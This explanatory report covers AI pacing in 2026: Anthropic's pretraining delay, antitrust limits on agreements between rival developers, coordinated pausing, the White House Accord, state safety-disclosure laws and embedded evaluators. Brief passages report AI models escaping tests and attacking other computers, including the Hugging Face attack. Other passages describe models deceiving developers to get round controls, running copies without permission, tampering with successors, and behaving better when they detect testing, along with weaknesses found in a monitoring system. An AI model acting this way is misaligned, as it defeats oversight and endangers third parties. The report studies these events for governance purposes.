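Anthropic's decision in November was more unusual because no faulty product or incident forced it. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions.

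Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists two further limits. Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers to detect misuse, and it restricted internal use of one frontier model until it had tested the model more. Customers keep the existing models. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the delay, "but far from all". He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

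Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. If investors reward caution, developers lose less by being cautious, which is how a race to the top should work. But one morning's trading is weak evidence that they do, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the same weekend.

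The delay may do little to slow dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research, and Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It is far shorter than six weeks presumably because Anthropic's other research continues. According to the same modelling, Anthropic's experimental 14-day waiting period would do more if the company continued it as AI research becomes automated.

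Lifland's estimate concerns the arrival of dangerous capabilities, while Amodei's description concerns a single company's next model, so the two don't conflict. The estimate also doesn't measure the better security and alignment that Anthropic wanted from the delay. Those improvements could lower the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule, depending on what the reassigned engineers achieve in the time.

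Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a delay is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a deception on that scale. That may be right, but the public would then depend on a whistleblower. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after the earlier pauses that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions to slow down.

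### Warnings that executives brushed aside

The day after OpenAI shelved Astra, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned the company's top executives months before the July attack on Hugging Face. They wrote in emails that they were concerned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the report (carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026), executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures.

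Some OpenAI employees raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter described these warnings in *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. Some of the staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

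OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese-language summary of the Times report. Pusateri conceded that OpenAI needs to improve faster and said it has slowed some of its AI development. According to the same summary, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other computers.

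Most of these accounts come from unnamed employees, but Times reporters saw the emails. The executives' answer is very direct evidence of competitive pressure, because they gave the release date as their reason to press on. It doesn't prove that more monitoring would have prevented the attack. OpenAI paused its training run and shelved Astra only after the attack had drawn worldwide attention, so its restraint in the autumn is weak evidence of how it would act without public scrutiny.

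Washington responded by asking for more restraint of the same kind. On the day of the Times report, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

### Whether a careful leader helps

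A company that wants rivals to copy its safety practices has more influence if its models are among the best, but better models also push rivals to move faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. He writes that the race to the top on safety works better for the leading company, though it still works to some extent for others.

Mowshowitz uses the concession to argue against him. He says Anthropic is "racing to superintelligence in order to also race to the top" and drawing its rivals into both races. That might be worthwhile if the practices at the top were good enough to make superintelligence safe, but Mowshowitz considers them woefully inadequate. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some of them argue the company has brought the whole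 industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't.

Another defence is that Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, supposes that things have about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and only 60 percent if a rival does. On those numbers, Anthropic does better to keep up while asking for rules that slow everyone. The numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends on Anthropic being right about how much safer it is than its rivals. Every developer can believe the same of itself, and if they all do,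 none will stop and each will think it is lowering the risk.

The disagreement is about whether rivals copy enough safety measures to make up for the time everyone loses. The spread of safety frameworks shows some copying, but the frameworks now contain weaker promises than Anthropic's first ones did. A good example also has limited effect in Gan's model, where one developer slowing down alone does far less than a common rule.

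### Whose interests the warnings serve

Karpf, who published his criticism in September, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but argues that commercial pressure distorts good intentions in predictable ways. He says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and that Anthropic can revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. As evidence that business comes first, he writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

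Anthropic went public in November. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares until it could make safety decisions with confidence, though Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Others share Karpf's suspicion. Fudan University published an analysis of an earlier Anthropic call for a slowdown. That call came days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares, and observers linked the call to the filing.

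A company's motive for issuing a warning doesn't show that the warning is false. Tobacco companies had an interest in denying that smoking was dangerous, and their critics were right to distrust them. But a company that warns of harm from its own product also gives evidence to regulators and to people who may sue it. Anthropic's leaked prospectus told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list risks in such documents, so the wording alone doesn't prove that the warning is sincere.

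Amodei's November proposals are a better answer, because some of them would leave Anthropic more exposed. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI law. A company that only wanted rules to hold back its rivals would have little reason to ask for either. Mowshowitz, who is hard on Anthropic elsewhere, strongly agrees with both.

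Karpf's point about revision is harder to answer, because Anthropic did drop its unconditional promise when it judged that being the only company to keep it could backfire. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging its own promise. Karpf wants government to enforce the rules and hold companies liable. Anthropic itself writes in its framework that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough.

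## Agreements between rival companies and competition law

Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise because holding back alone could backfire. An agreement between rivals would remove that worry, since each company would hold back only if the others did too. But an unenforced agreement fails when each side gains by breaking it, as both do in the two-developer example, so the companies would have to monitor one another and penalize violations.

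An agreement between frontier developers to release weaker models, or to release them later, works in much the same way as a cartel. Oil producers who want a higher price agree to pump less, check one another's output and punish anyone who pumps more. Developers who make such an agreement also give customers less than competition would. Their motive may be much better, but competition law protects customers from rivals who agree to compete less, and a good motive is not always a defence.

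### What the law forbids

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the rule only to unreasonable restraints. A company that decides on its own to slow down doesn't break the rule, because the rule requires an agreement. The agreement need not be in writing, since a court can infer one from emails, meetings and conduct that would make little sense without it. But the fact that several companies did the same thing at the same time doesn't alone prove that they agreed to do it.

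Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including those between rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that such an agreement did harm, and the companies can't defend it by arguing that it did some good.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their effects. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can respond by showing a benefit, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

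Executives who take part in a price-fixing cartel can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers who lose money through any illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss.

Safety is difficult to use as a defence even under the rule of reason, because the benefit has to be to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics code that stopped engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable, which was an argument to make to Congress.

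Frontier developers who agreed to slow down would be making a similar claim. They could try to argue that customers want safety, so an agreement on safety makes the product better. That argument works for faults that hurt the customer, such as a model that deletes files. It is less convincing for a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, which is the main danger pacing is supposed to reduce.

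European law has a similar rule in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In 2021 the European Commission used it to fine BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. The comparison with AI is not exact, because the exhaust agreement made the air dirtier, whereas an agreement between AI companies would aim to prevent harm. Still, the case shows that companies can form an illegal cartel by limiting the quality of their products, even if they never discuss prices.

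### From shared findings to a shared release date

An agreement generally gets riskier as the companies give up more of their freedom to compete. Going by how courts have treated other industries, four kinds of agreement between frontier developers run from safest to riskiest as follows:

| Agreement | What each company still decides alone | Main legal danger |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | All its own plans | Revealing those plans to rivals |
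| Use common test standards | What to do about the results | Designing a test to shut out a competitor |
| Stay below a joint limit on capabilities | Price, timing and everything below the limit | Giving customers worse models than competition would |
| Release on a joint date | Price and quality | Holding back supply together |

Suppose a developer discovers that a training method makes models hide their mistakes. If it tells its rivals, all of them can build better models, which benefits customers. But if it adds that it will delay its next model until spring because of the discovery, the rivals also learn that they can delay theirs without losing customers to it. A court could treat that exchange as evidence of an agreement to delay.

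Shared tests usually help customers too, by letting them compare products. They become a problem when companies use them against a competitor. Makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring once packed a fire-protection association's meeting with new members to vote down the use of plastic conduit, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust law. Large AI developers could shut out smaller rivals in a similar way, with a test that only a company with a big security team can pass.

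A joint limit on capabilities restricts what frontier developers compete on most. A narrow limit would be easier to defend. If companies agreed not to release models that can help design a new pathogen until there are safeguards, they could still compete on everything else. A ceiling on general ability would restrict competition more broadly, and a plaintiff could point to the narrower limit as a less restrictive way of getting the same benefit.

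A joint release date is even harder to justify because the date may have nothing to do with safety. It would delay safe models and still allow dangerous ones to be released once it arrived. An agreement to release only models that pass a certain safety test would prevent more harm and delay fewer products. However, the test has to be one that a model can pass, because otherwise the companies have in effect agreed not to release anything.

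### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, two researchers at GovAI worked out how rival developers could all stop when one of them finds something dangerous. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, divide their scheme into five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already on the market and stops publishing related research.
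3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds safeguards. The others do the same with their own models where necessary.
5. Everyone resumes work only after reaching a safety threshold. It may make sense to set this higher than the threshold that triggered the pause.

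A company's own safety framework lacks the third step. When OpenAI paused a training run in August 2026 after a model reached outside systems, it took only something like the second step. If that incident had counted as a failed test under the scheme, every other member would have had to stop work on similar models.

Alaga and Schuett considered four versions:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
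|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

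They like voluntary pausing least, though it would be the easiest to start. Money or prestige can outweigh public pressure to pause, and a developer that runs its own tests can make sure its models score below the threshold. Even one developer that doesn't take part might cause severe harm.

A contract would bind its members, but courts can rarely force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could break the agreement and pay the fine. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest penalties that are tied to revenue and large enough to deter this. A fixed sum would soon be too small to deter the leading companies at the growth rates Todd reports for them.

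The mutual auditor seemed to them the best compromise between what would benefit society and what developers might accept. One organisation would apply the same tests to every developer and would have enough access to notice some of the cheating. In 2023 they thought that only ARC Evals, since renamed METR, could take on this role. They expected developers to hesitate before giving an auditor so much power, since a pause might cost a developer billions of dollars. In the long run they wanted the law to require pauses, because they thought democratic institutions should deal with dangers to public safety.

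Members could also abuse the scheme. A leading developer might fake a failed test to hold its rivals back, and one that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose open testing methods and protection for whistleblowers. They reason that faking a result would take several teams, and any of them might reveal it.

Other problems are technical. Alaga and Schuett don't define which models count as similar or how dangerous a model must be to fail, and those definitions would determine how often the industry stops. Developers might keep improving their methods on small models during a pause and then make a large jump when it ended, which was also an objection to the six-month pause proposed that year. Some safety research also makes models more capable. A company may also release a different version of a model from the one the auditor tested. OpenAI gave outside testers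 a version of GPT-4 that differed from the one it released. An auditor could guard against this by comparing the two versions' answers to secret questions.

Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits. They cite a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom agreed that a company should pause development if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey strongly supports the second step, but it gives little indication of whether a company would stop because of a rival's model.

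The proposals treat antitrust law as one of the obstacles that could make the scheme fail. To lower the risk, they suggest that developers make their commitments independently, without discussing them, and that a developer reporting a dangerous capability not mention any plan to pause. A shared auditor could pass on such reports so that the companies need not talk to one another. Their authors expect separate contracts with a third party to be lawful, but note that they are not antitrust experts.

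Separate contracts with a mutual auditor may give AI developers less legal protection than hoped. American courts can find an agreement between rivals who each deal only with the same middleman, if each signed up on the understanding that the others would. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers through its separate e-book contracts with them. Coordinated pausing depends on a similar understanding, since no developer wants to stop unless it knows that its rivals will. A mutual auditor would make the scheme easier to police, but the companies would still need reason to believe a court would accept it.

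### How an agreement could become lawful

Antitrust specialists disagree about how much help the companies need. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities should get special protection. The Chamber quotes the answers without names and doesn't count them, so they are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

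Some of the panel would leave the law alone. One contributor accepted that companies might avoid useful cooperation for fear of being sued, but didn't think this justified another exception, and suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety. Congress already relaxed the rules somewhat for joint research with a 1984 law, under which companies that notify the government of a research venture are judged by the rule of reason and can avoid triple damages. That would help developers who want to study safety together, but not those who want to agree on a slowdown, because the law doesn't cover most agreements that restrict the members' other research.

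Another contributor opposed an exemption because it would leave the decision to the major developers. The contributor argued that these companies had already shown that their incentives do not lead them to prevent danger, so government should regulate them before harm occurs. Regulation would also avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that separately obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

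The most common answer was to reject an exemption but ask for guidance. A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, can give an advisory opinion. These letters and opinions can set limits as well as offer reassurance, and they are easier to change than a statute if the technology changes. One contributor wanted the agencies to reply promptly, and another doubted that today's agencies would handle this work well.

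Guidance doesn't stop customers and state governments from suing over an agreement that the Justice Department has no plans to challenge, and it doesn't bind the courts. It is therefore most useful for agreements near the top of the table above, where the companies would probably win anyway. Companies that agreed to a joint limit on capabilities would still be exposed to claims for triple damages.

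One panel member also warned the agencies not to weigh safety against competition, doubting that the agencies have the expertise and thinking that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids it. If agencies accept safety as an excuse for reducing competition, they might later have to accept many other social and economic aims as excuses too. This is a reason for guidance to explain which kinds of cooperation don't harm competition, rather than how much harm safety can justify.

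A statutory exemption could also stop private lawsuits, which guidance can't do. Alaga and Schuett note that other industries have received exemptions on matters of public importance. But most of the Chamber's panel distrusted the idea, because Congress might write a rule that soon became obsolete or served short-term politics. Industries also have a long history of using safety to justify standards that keep competitors out. At least one contributor was willing to consider an exemption, and argued that explicit coordination without either an exemption or guidance would put the law on a slippery slope.

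The government could also run the talks itself. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has allowed it to bring competitors together to prepare for emergencies and to give companies that follow an approved plan a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work, and federal officials supervise the meetings. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. This is still a statutory exemption, but officials can see what the companies agree to and can end the arrangement. This approach comes closest to the government help Amodei asked for in September.

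An official's approval alone does not give companies this protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court heard a case against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price. The companies argued that government officials had known about the programme and gone along with it. The Court held that this would not have made the programme legal, because the companies had not followed the procedure Congress had set for getting permission.

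### The dispute over an exemption

By the autumn of 2026, the leading AI companies were asking for an exemption from competition law. The FTC chair had doubts, and the administration accused the companies of "moat-digging", or using safety to protect themselves from challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

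Hanley and Rao therefore accept some cooperation. They and most of the Chamber's panel, who come from across the political spectrum, reject an exemption but leave room for companies to talk about safety. The two groups differ mainly over trust. The panel's majority thinks ordinary antitrust analysis, perhaps with some advice from the agencies, is enough to distinguish honest cooperation from a cartel, while Hanley and Rao believe the companies' request is itself dishonest.

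Whether a slowdown would protect leading AI companies from competition depends on its form. If every developer has to improve more slowly, the leaders stay ahead and face less pressure from smaller rivals. A fixed ceiling on capabilities lets the others catch up, because the leaders have to stop there. Expensive tests favour companies that can afford them. A blanket exemption from competition law would let the companies choose between these forms, so it is reasonable to suspect them of seeking to protect their position, even if their fear of AI is sincere. A narrower permission, with an expiry date, officials present and no discussion of prices, would be a better test of their motives.

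According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (21 September 2026), an antitrust suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development (SpaceXAI is Musk's AI company, xAI). The suit argues that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. This is the usual case against a cartel, since subscribers lose out if they would otherwise have had a better model for the same price.

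To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Altman and Musk publicly welcomed Amodei's essay that month, but people can support the same policy without promising one another anything. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, so the employees' statement, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, would be weak evidence of a conspiracy. Private messages about when to release models would be much stronger evidence.

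The suit makes restraint riskier even for companies that have made no agreement. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a week after the AP report, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Each gave its own reasons and was free to decide alone. But a plaintiff could present several such delays as a pattern, and the companies would then have to show that they had decided separately. Published test results would help them do so, which gives a company that wants to slow down a legal reason, as well as a safety reason, to explain its decision in public.

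### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the broadest safety agreement so far between American AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term instead of the old one.

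Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control under the accord:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
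3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

The pact contains no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. But the pact's third layer depends on outsiders doing so. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left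 out the FTC.

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Zuckerberg called the accord a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology and society, thought it was the wrong approach. Duball quotes him arguing that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the AI race itself would reduce the danger.

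The accord carries a fairly low risk under competition law. Companies would each control and test their own models and would discuss standards together, but the accord doesn't limit capabilities or set release dates. Leaving out those limits makes it easier to defend in court, but Gan criticised the omission. Of the steps in coordinated pausing, the accord includes the testing and some of the repairs. If an auditor finds a dangerous capability at one company, none of the four layers requires that company to warn the others or requires the others to stop.

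The regular meetings could lead to something stronger, but they also carry the legal risk. Huang said after the signing that the developers were "moving together as one", which is much more reassuring if he meant safety tests than if he meant products. The president's approval would not protect the developers if they began discussing release dates, just as officials' approval did not protect the oil companies in 1940.

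On 6 November, more than five weeks after the signing, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord still didn't define who may carry out the outside assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both claim to have kept the commitment after reviews of very different quality. A company could even hire the firm that had helped design its controls. Desai runs a business that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. She wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods and disclosure of conflicts. Competition law usually allows common test standards like these, so the companies could settle them at their regular meetings without waiting for an exemption.

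## Disclosure, audits and evaluators inside companies

No official can enforce the White House Accord, but three states have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Officials, journalists, investors and rivals can then compare a company's conduct with its promises, and the company's own employees will often know if a published claim is wrong.

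California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can sue a company that does so, unless the statement was reasonable and the company made it in good faith. But a company that truthfully reports a dangerous model has complied with the law, and SB 53 gives no official the power to stop the release. Disclosure then helps only if others react, for example if customers go elsewhere or legislators pass a stricter law.

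### What the three state laws require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before (Goodwin, 2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December but thought it was not specific enough. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

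| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million the year before | The same |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
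| Outside audit | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York and California both consider the compute that went into a model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Lawmakers knew that a revenue threshold could miss some dangers, and wrote in the bill that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

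Companies in California may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The state sends no inspectors to read that version, so it relies partly on employees to expose a false report. SB 53 strengthens protection for people who report safety violations, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

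New York gives its regulator more powers and resources. The new office can write detailed rules without going back to the legislature, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and, if they are privately held, their owners. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that they will share the cost of administration.

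State reporting duties may not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, one of the two developments that made pacing urgent in 2026. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives New York's definition of a critical safety incident. It includes a catastrophic risk that materializes and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and the developer wasn't running a test designed to provoke the deception. California's definition is much the same. The attack injured nobody and did little damage, so a state would have had to argue that the agents involved deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

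The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. New York's original maximums were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company that breaks the law may lose more through bad publicity or private lawsuits than it pays to the state, but neither is certain.

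Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires safety frameworks and incident reports. It will also be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California nearly required audits too. A State Assembly committee amended an earlier draft of SB 53 to require annual audits from 2030, which would have given the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require them. The Illinois requirement starts two years earlier than California's would have. The California auditors would have checked whether each developer followed its own safety protocols. They would have caught developers that broke their commitments, but a developer that committed to very little could have passed easily.

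### One national rule or a federal minimum

Congress can override state laws on a subject by passing its own, which lawyers call preemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues for a single national standard in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). He says differing state laws would be hard for regulators to enforce and would divert developers' resources from safety, especially at small companies. States also lack the classified information and technical staff to judge national security risks. Until Congress acts, Lehane wants states to copy one another's laws, so that a national standard emerges from state legislation.

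There is also a democratic argument for a national rule. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule on training in one large state affects people across the country, including those who can't vote in that state.

Amodei prefers a federal minimum that states can exceed, and in 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to block state laws without replacing them with a federal one. Mowshowitz would let Congress override state laws on frontier AI only on specific matters that a federal law already covers, though he sees room for national rules on more ordinary subjects, such as deepfakes and the labelling of AI content.

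So far, state laws have caused little of the confusion Lehane fears. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and a company can meet both states' deadlines for reporting incidents by meeting the shorter one. Small companies are exempt from most of the requirements. But if Congress had made California's rules the national maximum in 2025, Illinois could not have added audits. The case for a single national rule would be stronger if states began to require incompatible tests, or tests that need access to secret information.

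President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that his executive order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money, but that New York went ahead with the RAISE Act. The midterms have made a federal law blocking state AI laws less likely. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology business, points out that a bill from the new Democratic Congress would still need the president's signature.

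### How embedded evaluators work

A company chooses what to include in its published reports. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can compare those reports with internal records.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access to a finished model isn't enough. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. But a company uses its models internally long before then, and a misaligned one might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo, a safety research company, argues that tests of final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because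 the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing holds regardless.

METR had tried something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning that the models write out before they answer.

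Amodei's September plan went further. Its embedded evaluators would also check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic announced the first arrangement of this kind on 15 October, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Appointment. Anthropic chooses the evaluators. It started with METR and is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face.
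2. Payment. METR lives mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, nor donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of the companies' models.
3. Access. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.
4. Publication. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

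The details of access and publication come from a Ukrainian news report on the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

When METR finds a problem, it can publish the finding and hope the company acts. It worked with Redwood Research, another safety group, on a three-week exercise inside OpenAI that found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected working systems, but METR has not verified this. So even when a company fixes the problems an evaluator finds, the public may have only the company's statement that it did.

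### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is the best test so far of what evaluators can achieve with inside access. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting before the October announcement, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR studied records and interviewed employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not request or receive access to unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but the access still exceeded METR's expectations.

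The access gave METR facts that no outsider could have had, including the date each model became available to most employees, which let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Internal records were also more useful than staff impressions. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model had made their own work about 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before.

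That estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers uncertainty in the scores but not in the choice of models to compare. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Its team did not all agree on the overall figure and would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3.

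METR also checked the public claims in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is one of the thresholds in its safety framework. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

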